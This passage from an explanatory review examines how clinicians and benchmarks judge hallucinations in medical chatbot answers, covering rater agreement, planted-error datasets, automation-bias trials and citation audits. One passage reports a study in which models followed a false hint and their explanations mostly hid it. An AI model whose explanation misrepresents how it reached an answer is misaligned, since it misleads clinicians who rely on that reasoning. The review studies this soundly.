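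In the main result, sources with fewer hallucinations tended to get better labels. Colelough and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.71 between hallucination rate and average label, with p = 0.058. This measure compares two rank orders, and would be −1 if ranking the sources from fewest to most hallucinations gave the same order as ranking them from best to worst labels. With only eight sources, the correlation is fragile, and exchanging two neighbouring ranks could move it to −0.74, which would pass the usual 5% threshold. The researchers call the association preliminary.

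The two quantities also may not be independent. The researchers say they derived each model's hallucination rate from error and severity counts together with the raters' rankings and labels. The usefulness score is the average of those same labels. If the labels helped determine both quantities, some correlation was built in. The table the researchers cite for the error counts contains only the numbers of ratings and the agreement between raters.

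The paper's model sizes are also inconsistent. In the paper, hallucinations fall from 27.1% for a model with 1 billion parameters to 9.3% for one with 70 billion, and "bad" labels from clinicians fall from 15.4% to 4.1%. But Falcon 3, the smallest of the six public models the raters saw, has 10 billion parameters. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model appears only on the automatic leaderboard, in 21st place out of 25. The paper doesn't explain where clinicians' labels for a model of that size came from.

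Some of the examples raise the same question. The researchers report that six of the eight models made mistakes when listing the contraindications to metformin, a diabetes drug, but the raters' table covers only free-text formats and has no list questions. They also report that inverse questions led to 6–9% more hallucinations. Their example changes "which tuberculosis drug is safe with HIV?" to "which is not safe?", but in the competition's inverse items the model must find a mistake in a supplied answer.

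It is unclear exactly what the raters saw. In the 2025 overview, Colelough and colleagues describe mixing the reference answer in with the others. If it wasn't identified as the reference, raters had nothing to check the other answers against, and a "good" label is a plausibility rating. In the 2026 paper, raters view "the reference answer plus anonymous model outputs", which sounds more like comparing the outputs with a known correct answer.

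A correlation across eight sources doesn't show how raters judged individual answers from any one source. Raters could prefer the more accurate models on average and still label most of those models' hallucinated answers as good. The researchers could check this by marking the unsupported claims in each answer and counting how many "good" answers contained one, but they have published only averages for whole models.

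### What the figures do establish

In the first experiment, Llama-70B-Instruct wrote faulty items even when it was given a correct passage. Reviewers who could see the passage objected to between a sixth and a fifth of the items, and to about a tenth of the free-text ones. This fits the previous section's explanation of why models go beyond a supplied source or misread it, but the flags don't show which of these happened, or whether the question was just badly designed.

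The study also shows that relevance scores are nearly useless for filtering material like this by quality. Dropping every item below the top relevance score would have removed only 67 of the 5,543, while reviewers who had the textbook passage raised more than a thousand flags. An accurate summary is that reviewers, identified in 2025 as paid medical students, flagged roughly 17–20% of the question-answer pairs that the model wrote from textbook passages, and that 98.8% of 5,543 pairs got the top score for relevance to general practice.

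## What clinicians' ratings of answers capture, and how far raters agree

In a typical rating study, researchers ask several chatbots medical questions, remove anything that identifies the system, and have a few experts score the answers. The experts usually rate accuracy, completeness and possible harm on scales from 1 to 5. Often they see only the question and the answer, so their accuracy scores reflect how plausible the answer seems to them.

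### Physicians and lay readers rating the same answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians, most at resident level, and ten lay people rated the same 90 chatbot answers. The researchers had asked the models to be concise, and no rater knew which model had written which answer.

| Average score (1–5) | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
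| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay people: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay people: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw a clear difference in completeness and almost none in logic. The researchers capped the length of Claude's answers, which may have made them less complete. Lay people trusted all three models about equally. Their trust in Gemini's answers rose with the physicians' accuracy scores (correlation 0.47), but their trust in ChatGPT's answers hardly did (0.03). Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate. These correlations are rough because there were only 30 answers per model.

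The physicians could also mark an answer as containing a hallucinated fact. They did so once in 450 readings (five physicians each read 90 answers). But their average accuracy scores were only 3.5 to 4, so they had reservations that they didn't call hallucinations. Perhaps these short answers contained few invented facts, or perhaps the physicians missed some because they had no source to check. Nobody checked the claims separately, so we can't tell from this experiment which explanation is right.

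"Faithful" in the paper's title refers to whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer, which is different from whether the answer is "supported". To test faithfulness, the researchers added a false hint, such as "the correct answer is option B", to 100 medical exam questions. The models picked the hinted option 74–85% of the time, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. Someone reading only the explanation would usually have seen a medical argument for the wrong option, with no sign of the hint.

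### Scores near the top of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when nearly every answer gets a top score, as with relevance in the textbook study. In July 2026, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and readability of five large language models*, asked five chatbots 15 common questions about rectal prolapse, in which the rectum slips out of place. Two colorectal specialists scored the 75 answers, and the median accuracy score was 5 out of 5. They rated 69 answers fully accurate and found only minor inaccuracies in the other six.

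The same specialists also looked for critical omissions, meaning missing information that could affect when a patient seeks care or which treatment they choose. Of the 50 answers eligible for this test, six had a critical omission. Five of the six came from DeepSeek, making up half of its eligible answers. However, DeepSeek's median score on a general quality scale was 4 out of 5, the same as that of the other four chatbots.

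These specialists had more help than most raters, because the researchers had drawn up a checklist for each question from clinical guidelines. That is probably why they noticed the omissions. Under the scoring rules, an omission lowered the accuracy score only if it made the answer's main conclusion misleading, so an answer could score 5 for accuracy and still lack a warning that a patient needed. The high accuracy scores may well be deserved, since many of the questions were basic ("What is rectal prolapse?"), but they are weak evidence of how the same chatbots would handle harder ones.

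In a much larger study, the models' average scores also cluster near the top of the scale. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used 507 clinical scenarios written by Kenyan nurses. Family physicians, working in pairs, scored answers from five models and from Kenyan doctors on 11 scales. For agreement with medical guidelines, the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72 and the doctors 2.86. The researchers conclude that the models' answers were more accurate and safer than the doctors'.

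The models had an important advantage in the comparison because their answers were longer. The doctors wrote by hand, as if advising a nurse, and their median answer was 100 words. The models had instructions to answer as a professor of primary healthcare, and their median lengths ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer can cover more of what a rater hopes to find and so score higher for completeness, but it also contains more claims that could be unsupported. The researchers did not measure hallucinations directly, so a high score for guideline agreement reflects the impression of two experienced physicians rather than a count of claims that match a guideline.

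Raters sometimes give chatbot answers low scores. In *Comparative evaluation of the quality, reliability, and readability*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected 100 chatbot answers about high blood pressure in pregnancy. An obstetrician compared the answers with current guidance and found factual inaccuracies in 19, 18 of them from one Chinese model, Wenxin Yiyan. Two other raters gave that model a median of 1 out of 5 for overall quality, so in this case the quality ratings agreed with the check against guidance.

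The obstetrician rated all 20 of Gemini's answers "generally accurate", but Gemini's median score for overall quality was only 2. Its text was among the hardest to read, which may have lowered that score. An overall score combines accuracy with readability, usefulness and tone, so it can understate or overstate accuracy.

### Experts who rejected the chatbot's answers

Experts in one study rated a chatbot's answers very poorly but disagreed about its errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT 3.5, then the free version, 70 consecutive questions that hospital staff had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany. Nearly all the questions concerned a particular patient, and many involved drug interactions. Three evaluators saw each question with the centre's answer and the chatbot's, unlabelled and in random order. The evaluators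 were a resident with one year of experience, a resident with four, and a clinical pharmacologist with 23.

All three gave the centre's answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and the chatbot's answers a median of 2. They also said which answer was better and whether they had found any factual errors.

| | 1 year | 4 years | 23 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the centre's answer | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
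| Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | 45.7% | 32.9% | 55.7% |
| Found a factual error in the centre's answer | 5.7% | 7.1% | 17.1% |

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle three raters. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.943 for preference and 0.486 for factual errors, a level the researchers class as insufficient. Given the published counts, the lower value means that two evaluators judging whether answers contained an error disagreed, on average, on one answer in five.

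Some of that disagreement came from the question, which asked about wrong information. The evaluators' comments show that they sometimes counted missing information as an error too. Experience also mattered, but more experienced evaluators didn't always find more errors. The pharmacologist found the most, while the resident with four years' experience found fewer in the chatbot's answers than the resident with one year. If only one of them had rated the answers, the chatbot's published error rate could have been anywhere from a third to more than half.

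The near-unanimous preference is weaker evidence than it seems because the blinding failed. The evaluators, who had also co-written the paper, correctly identified the chatbot's answer in at least 69 of the 70 cases. They may have marked its answers down partly because a chatbot wrote them. Still, some of the errors were glaring. ChatGPT described tazobactam, which doctors give alongside an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The model is long obsolete, so its error rates can't be used to judge current systems. The study does show that experts can agree almost completely on which answer is better but much less on which answers contain mistakes.

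### Why lopsided ratings make agreement hard to measure

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high for an uninteresting reason: two raters who approve nearly everything will usually agree, even if neither reads the answers. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater approved answers at random while keeping the same overall approval rate. Suppose two doctors judge 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 90 of them.

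| | Both accept | Both reject | Disagree | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doctor accepts 50 | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Each doctor accepts 95 | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Raw agreement is 90% in both rows. In the second row, the doctors never reject the same answer, so there is no evidence that they can recognize a bad one, and a kappa near zero fairly reflects this.

Kappa can also fall when bad answers are rarer, even if the raters are equally skilled. Suppose each doctor classifies 95% of answers correctly and their mistakes are independent. If half the answers are bad, kappa is 0.81. If only 5% are bad, it drops to 0.45, because the doctors would agree more often by chance. A low kappa from a study of mostly good answers therefore doesn't prove that its raters were careless, and kappas from studies with different shares of bad answers aren't directly comparable.

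The textbook study by Colelough and colleagues is an extreme case. Two reviewers scored 2,501 of the question-answer pairs and disagreed on 72, so raw agreement was 97.1%. If one reviewer gave the top score and the other a lower one in each disagreement, and every other pair got two top scores, chance agreement would also be about 97% and kappa about −0.01.

The paper's abstract gives a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.92. This version of kappa penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size, so scores of 5 and 1 count sixteen times as heavily as scores of 5 and 4. Weighting alone can't explain the difference, since the weighted figure would also be about zero if no pair had received two low scores. A figure above 0.9 would require the reviewers to agree on nearly all of the 67 low scores in the collection and differ by only a point or so elsewhere. That is possible only if most of the 67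 were among the 45% of items that had a second reviewer. The researchers don't explain how they calculated the figure.

The alpha of 0.943 in the pharmacotherapy study similarly depends on how the votes are categorised. Only 3 of the evaluators' 210 votes went to the chatbot. If each vote counts as "centre" or "chatbot", the votes are so lopsided that alpha is about −0.01. If each of the 140 answers counts as "preferred" or "not preferred", exactly half the verdicts fall into each group, and alpha is 0.943, which matches the published figure. This second calculation better describes how consistent the evaluators were, but a reader who saw only the −0.01 would have concluded that they were guessing.

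Some researchers avoid kappa's sensitivity to lopsided ratings by fixing chance agreement in advance. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct. Raw agreement averaged 84.1% and ordinary kappa 0.61. A version of kappa that sets chance agreement at one half gave 0.68. Raw agreement and ordinary kappa were furthest apart for two models that got 14% and 17% of their answers right, so the gap widens when most answers are rated wrong, as it does when most are rated right.

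Kappa with a fixed chance level has the opposite weakness, because raters who approve everything get a perfect score. For the five-point relevance scores in the textbook study, using a fixed chance level would change kappa from −0.01 to 0.96. Readers need the number of items in each category, or at least the share with the top score, to interpret either kind of kappa.

In the Kenyan study, the crowding of scores near the top of the scales explains only part of the poor agreement between raters. Weighted kappa for the models' answers ranged from −0.10 to 0.40 depending on the model and the scale, and crowding would lower it. But scores for the doctors' answers varied much more, and kappa for those was still only 0.07 to 0.55. The physicians who rated the answers had trained together on the scales, so they seem to have disagreed about what a good answer was.

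### What raters agree about

Many studies don't report how far raters agree. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-Eval*, looked at 14 earlier studies in which experts rated medical answers and found agreement figures in only four. They then tested whether raters agree more when they judge one sentence at a time. Six physicians rated 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third of them written by doctors and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer, sometimes as a whole and sometimes sentence by sentence.

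Agreement on correctness rose from 0.74 for whole answers to about 0.90 for sentences. Agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, presumably because it is hard to say whether a single sentence addresses a question that the whole answer is meant to address. These figures use a fixed chance level, so part of the 0.90 may reflect that most sentences were correct. But when the researchers combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence was, agreement was still 0.88. Asking about smaller units seems to help raters agree on facts, although it takes longer, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. A physician who judges a sentence from memory is still rating its plausibility, even if colleagues agree.

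HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, includes about 61,000 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a chatbot's reply met a written criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77% of all judgements were favourable, physicians giving verdicts at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35%. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little below 0.4.

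The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the seven most unusual graders barely changed the rate of disagreement, so the disagreement was not due to a few unusually strict physicians. Physicians tended to agree on clearly good and clearly bad replies and to disagree on those in between, but this is partly true by definition because the same verdicts were used to measure quality.

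Missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation mattered more. The odds of disagreement were then about two and a half times as high as when nothing was uncertain, probably because physicians fill in missing details differently, for example by assuming a patient has normal kidneys. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written cases would not remove most of it.

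Raters agree more when what they are judging is definite. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), five experts scored answers about real clinical cases. The reliability of their average score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.94 for the Western diagnosis and 0.75 for instructions on how to take a remedy. For the average score of the five physicians in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, it was 0.49. An average of five scores is more reliable than one person's score. By the standard conversion, the reliability of a single physician in that study was only about 0.16, so one physician's score would have been a very poor guide to how a colleague would score the same answer.

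Raters can disagree even when they have the source. Kim and colleagues had seven annotators with medical training mark hallucinations in models' accounts of 20 published hospital cases. Agreement, measured as overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the level of risk. In one example, GPT-4o had put the events of a case in order. One annotator objected that it had left out the patient's gastric bypass six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis. Another objected to the handling of two visits to the doctor, and a third to findings placed at the wrong point in the timeline. Because each annotator found a different fault, their combined list was more complete than any single annotator's, which is a reason to use several people and keep all their comments instead of just averaging their scores.

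The choice of panel can also change the result. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a second group of human experts re-scored 30 cases, and their scores matched the original experts' scores less closely than those from a jury of language models did. The jury's closer match doesn't mean the original scores were correct.

### What users report noticing

Surveys instead measure how often people remember running into errors in their own work. In late 2024, Kim and colleagues surveyed 75 people, 70 of whom gave complete responses. They describe it as a survey of clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 were physicians; 29 were medical researchers, and 15 were data scientists or analysts.

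Thirty-seven respondents said they had encountered hallucinations, most often in literature reviews. Fifty-one said they dealt with them by checking other sources. Of the 59 who rated the impact of hallucinations, 31 called it low or nil and seven called it high or very high. Kim and colleagues suggest that many users have found ways to cope with them.

That may be true of the errors people caught, but respondents could report only the hallucinations they had noticed, so the survey would miss a convincing one that nobody checked. Someone who reported no hallucinations might have used the tools rarely, used them for easy tasks, or believed everything they read. The impact ratings also leave out unnoticed errors, and an error that someone catches usually does less damage than one they act on. To estimate how many errors clinicians miss, researchers need texts in which they already know where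 the errors are.

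## Experiments that ask experts to find planted errors

Researchers can make such texts by planting the errors themselves. The velmorane passage gives a starting dose of 5 mg in severe kidney disease. A researcher could write one answer with that dose and another with 10 mg, show each doctor one of them, and count how many accept the wrong dose.

The count gives a miss rate, m, which is the share of faulty answers that readers accept. It means little without the false-alarm rate, f, the share of sound answers that they reject, since a doctor who rejects everything never misses an error. Even together, m and f don't give u, the share of top-rated answers that contain an unsupported claim, because u also depends on how common faulty answers are. If a share b of all answers is faulty, and accepting an answer stands in for giving it the top rating, then

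u = b·m / (b·m + (1 − b)(1 − f))

Suppose doctors miss two-thirds of the faulty answers and accept every sound one. If 22% of all answers are faulty, the share of accepted answers that are faulty (u) is about 16%. If only 5% are faulty, u is about 3%. Researchers who plant errors choose the overall share of faulty answers (b) themselves, so their experiments can show how well people catch errors, but not how many errors get through in practice.

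### Answers that differ by a word

MedFabric, a data set from Kwok and colleagues, contains 646 pairs of answers to questions from medical research. One answer in each pair is meant to be sound, and the other contains a planted error that usually changes about one word.

| Type of change | Example (sound → planted error) | Share of pairs | Caught by one detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | TNF-α → IL-6 inhibits a gene in fat tissue | 54.2% | 66.2% |
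| Number | Plaque density below 60 → 50 HU predicts heart trouble | 30.5% | 76.5% |
| Negation | Mortality rises in people with → without head injuries | 10.7% | 58.8% |
| Direction | A higher → lower incidence of red-cell transfusions | 2.6% | 82.4% |
| Added clause | (no example given) | 2.0% | 66.7% |

A reader can't spot any of these errors from the wording alone. TNF-α and IL-6 are both signalling proteins involved in inflammation, and a threshold of 50 HU (Hounsfield units, which measure density on a CT scan) looks as reasonable as 60.

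The last column comes from an automated detector that could use the source passages. It missed negations most often, presumably because every other word still matched the passage. Its high score on direction is based on fewer than 20 pairs. The detector found 73% of one-word changes and 60% of changes longer than ten words, so smaller changes were no harder to catch.

Kwok and colleagues built their pairs from *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an older collection with a similar purpose. (MedHallu is a different data set from MedHalu.) Pandit, Xu and colleagues had a language model write a hallucinated answer to each of 10,000 research questions that already had a true answer. Three other models were then given both answers, without the source, and chose the more accurate one. The researchers generally kept a hallucinated answer if at least one of the three models chose it, and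 labelled it "hard" if all three did. On the hard answers, the best detector had an F1 of only 0.625. F1 combines the share of hallucinations that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

Some of the answers that MedHallu labels hallucinations are true. One of its four categories is incomplete information, and the example is answering "How does penicillin treat strep throat?" with "Penicillin kills bacteria," which is true but leaves out how the drug works. Misinterpretation of the question makes up 76% of the collection, and the example is a correct description of vitamin C that doesn't address the question about sepsis. A doctor who accepts either statement as accurate hasn't missed a medical error. Invented evidence, which most people would call a hallucination, makes up 0.5% of the collection.

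MedHallu has a further weakness as a test of fact-checking because people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the hallucinated ones. Kwok and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word choice alone, and it told the two apart with 88% accuracy. To remove this clue, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each true answer in its own style before planting an error in the rewritten version. Similar classifiers then did little or no better than chance.

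The researchers also filtered the pairs for difficulty, keeping only those where a model judge preferred the altered answer to the sound one. MedFabric is therefore a collection of hard cases, and results on it don't show how often readers miss a typical error. The pairs were also hard for two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, which identified the planted error in both answer orders on 38% and 41% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing.

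Filtering like this could also favour pairs in which the altered answer isn't clearly wrong. Three annotators reviewed 120 pairs, and the researchers settled the 73 disputed ones by checking the full source document. They confirmed a factual error in 85.8% of the sample. Most of the rest contained unsupported claims, which the evidence neither stated nor contradicted. Kwok and colleagues still count these as hallucinations, although some may be true. Added clauses made up only 2% in their automatic sorting, so many of the unsupported claims probably arose when GPT-4o swapped one term for another that the source didn't discuss.

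### What the annotators and the models scored

The same three annotators provided the human score on MedFabric. They had biomedical training, lived in the United States and earned $50 an hour. For each pair, they saw the question, a passage of evidence and both answers, with the differing words highlighted. They marked each answer as correct, containing an error or unsure, and had no time limit. Individually, they scored a macro F1 of 54.2 to 57.5. Their majority vote scored 53.3, compared with about 50 for random guessing. On the pairs with a confirmed contradiction, the majority vote scored 58.5.

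These scores are very low for people who could see exactly where the two answers differed, but they aren't evidence about practising doctors. The paper's abstract calls the annotators "expert clinicians", but the methods mention only biomedical training, and the limitations section says licensed clinicians would give a firmer estimate.

Kwok and colleagues attribute this result to the passages, which they say often lacked the fact that would have exposed the error. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their automatic search found the right passage for 93–97% of questions, and GPT-4o scored 89.5 with the passages the search returned. If the annotators read the same passages, the deciding fact was usually there. The annotators may have seen shorter extracts or struggled with dense research abstracts from unfamiliar specialties.

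Independent guesses would give a kappa of about zero, so the annotators' kappa of 0.42 suggests they weren't simply guessing, although the paper describes it as near chance. They must often have reached the same wrong verdict, perhaps by accepting both answers. The planted errors made it possible to count how many the annotators missed, but the published macro F1 score doesn't show this because it combines missed errors with false alarms.

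The models judged one answer at a time, after seeing five worked examples. Kwok and colleagues varied the passage that came with it.

| Macro F1 | Right passage | Passage found by search | No passage | Wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 89.5 | 60.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.1 | 68.2 | 57.4 | 35.0 |

The abstract combines figures from two models when it describes a strong model that falls from 91% to 35% after getting a wrong passage. The 91% is from GPT-4o, and the 35% is from Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

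According to the paper, the models relied on the wrong passage and it misled them. But Qwen3-4B, at least, may instead have labeled nearly every answer fabricated, since its score of 35.0 is close to the 33.3 it would get by giving every answer the same label. Those labels would be reasonable judgments of whether the passage supports the answers, but not of whether the answers are correct.

Even BioMistral-7B, which its developers had trained further on medical text, scored only 34.3 without a passage and 40.2 with the right one. All of these models are much weaker than the current best, which may answer more questions correctly without a passage. A wrong passage could also affect newer models less, but that needs testing.

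Kwok and colleagues propose that a detector should abstain when the search seems to have failed. They tested a detector on equal numbers of right and wrong passages, and its macro F1 over all cases was 61.0. They then let it skip cases where the question and the passage had few words in common. When it answered only half the cases, its macro F1 on those was 74.2, and 99% of them had the right passage.

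The detector had sent the cases with wrong passages to a human reviewer, who would have to check half of the material, but it had not become better at judging any particular answer. The wrong passages were also easy to recognize, with an average word similarity to the question of 0.03, against 0.37 for the right ones. A search in a working pipeline is more likely to return a closely related passage, such as the dosing section for the right drug in the wrong group of patients. That passage would share most of its words with the question and pass the filter.

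### Faulty drafts of messages to patients

In 2025, Biro and colleagues ran a simulation that was closer to ordinary practice than showing doctors two answers with the differences highlighted. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the study. Twenty primary care doctors from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area went through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, including false statements and harmful omissions.

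On average, the doctors left the errors in 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one of the 20 doctors dealt with all four. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each draft, which accounts for 52 of the roughly 53 misses across the 80 reviews. The four errors must therefore have been almost equally hard to catch, so the average doesn't come from one unusually obscure error.

Of the 20 doctors, 18 agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 15 that they were safe to use and 14 that they were accurate. These opinions are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But the opinions alone would not have revealed that the doctors were passing most of the errors on to patients.

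The study counted an error as missed if it was still in the reply the doctor sent. Some doctors may not have known the relevant fact, while others may have skimmed the draft or thought the error too minor to fix. The study had no group of doctors who wrote replies without a draft, so it didn't measure how many similar mistakes they would make on their own. This comparison is particularly important for omissions, since a busy doctor writing without a draft could easily leave out the same warning.

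Real inboxes differ from the simulation in two ways that reduce the danger. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies of such tools. In three early pilots with live patient records, staff used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of the drafts. In one of these pilots, they sent 2.6% with little or no editing. Serious errors may also be rarer than the four in 18 the doctors faced in the simulation. In a study of GPT-4 drafts replying to invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% posed a risk of severe harm or death.

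If doctors missed two-thirds of those dangerous drafts and accepted all the other drafts, about 5% of the accepted drafts would carry that risk. The true figure could be lower if dangerous errors are easier to notice, or higher if doctors stop looking for errors because they rarely see them.

### Trials that give doctors faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of whether a model's errors make doctors perform worse than they would have with sound advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In the trial, 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One group got error-free suggestions, and the other got suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors.

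According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, and doctors in the group given faulty advice did significantly worse. The comparison probably understates the harm to doctors who read the errors, because each group included some who never consulted the model. If the advice affected only the 70% who did, its average effect on them would be about 1.4 times the difference between the groups.

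All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course evidently didn't fully protect them against the planted errors, but the trial can't show whether it helped because there was no untrained group for comparison.

There is better evidence for warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a percentage score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. Reviewers marked each doctor's reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in.

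The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or very small. Because the doctors received the general accuracy figure and the traffic lights together, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

It is also unclear whether the doctors became more careful. A red light means that three other models flagged a recommendation as doubtful, and a doctor can use that information without looking at the case any more closely. If doctors use the light this way, the method depends on those models detecting the error. They may do that well when researchers have inserted an error into otherwise good advice, and less well when all the models would give the same outdated advice. Adding a group that received only a general reminder to check the advice would help to separate the effect of greater care from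 the effect of a second opinion.

Doctors can over-rely on AI even when it writes no prose. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast imaging, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

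| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Good advice presumably raised the scores in the middle column, so bad advice explains only part of the drop between the columns. A third set of readings without any suggestion would have shown how much each kind of advice contributed.

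Seniority also seemed to protect doctors from automation bias in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which 20 radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases. The more senior residents' estimated odds of automation bias were less than a tenth of their juniors' (odds ratio 0.09). An effect that large from 20 people is likely to shrink in a bigger study, as the researchers imply by calling for larger groups.

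### Fluent text and belief

Psychologists have found that people tend to treat a statement as truer when it is easy to process. They usually show this by repeating statements, and they call the result the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) showed people false statements, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. People rated the falsehoods as more likely to be true if they had seen them before, even when a separate test showed that they knew the right answer. *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) reported a similar result without repetition, using statements printed in colours that were easier or harder to read.

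This could explain why a doctor might accept a claim that they could have corrected if asked directly. They may know the right dose, for example, but not stop to recall it while reading. But those experiments used trivia and varied how often or how clearly people saw a sentence, whereas a chatbot's fluency lies in its grammar, organization and confident tone. It's unclear whether the effects are equally strong for chatbot answers, or whether they persist when a doctor is responsible for a patient.

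There is little evidence on clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly. The study that comes closest to testing it is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which asked 623 lay people to decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone received the same kind of AI prediction, but the researchers varied what came with it. The AI was right on 10 of each person's 12 images.

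| What came with the AI's prediction | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| A written explanation by GPT-4V | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations often applied loose criteria to ambiguous features, for instance by saying that one half of a harmless mole didn't match the other, and rarely described signs that weren't in the picture. Zewe's MIT News article on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. A vague explanation contains less that a reader can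 check and reject.

Even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fluency, because a written explanation adds reasons as well as smooth prose, and lay people may have relied on the reasons. A cleaner test would plant the same error in a polished answer and in a clumsy one that makes the same claims, then compare how often readers miss it.

The 153 primary care doctors in the study had the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. That is encouraging, but their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. A test on conditions that the doctors usually recognize would better measure their resistance to bad advice.

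Medical students given the same task deferred more to wrong advice than the doctors did. Xu, the lead author, suggests that an expert checks an explanation against what they already know, while a novice treats it as part of the evidence. A doctor who reviews a finished draft always sees the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Doctors in the experiment deferred more when they saw the suggestion first, especially when it came with a written explanation.

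## Audits of whether cited sources support the answer

Many chatbots now attach references to their answers, which lets a reader check a claim without knowing the subject. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, divide this check into three questions: whether the source is real, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough evidence for the particular patient and decision.

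Suppose a chatbot advises starting velmorane at 10 mg for a patient with severe kidney disease, and cites a trial. The trial may not exist, or it may have tested only 20 mg. It may also have tested 10 mg with good results, but only in people with healthy kidneys. Such a trial would support a general claim about the dose, but not the advice for this patient.

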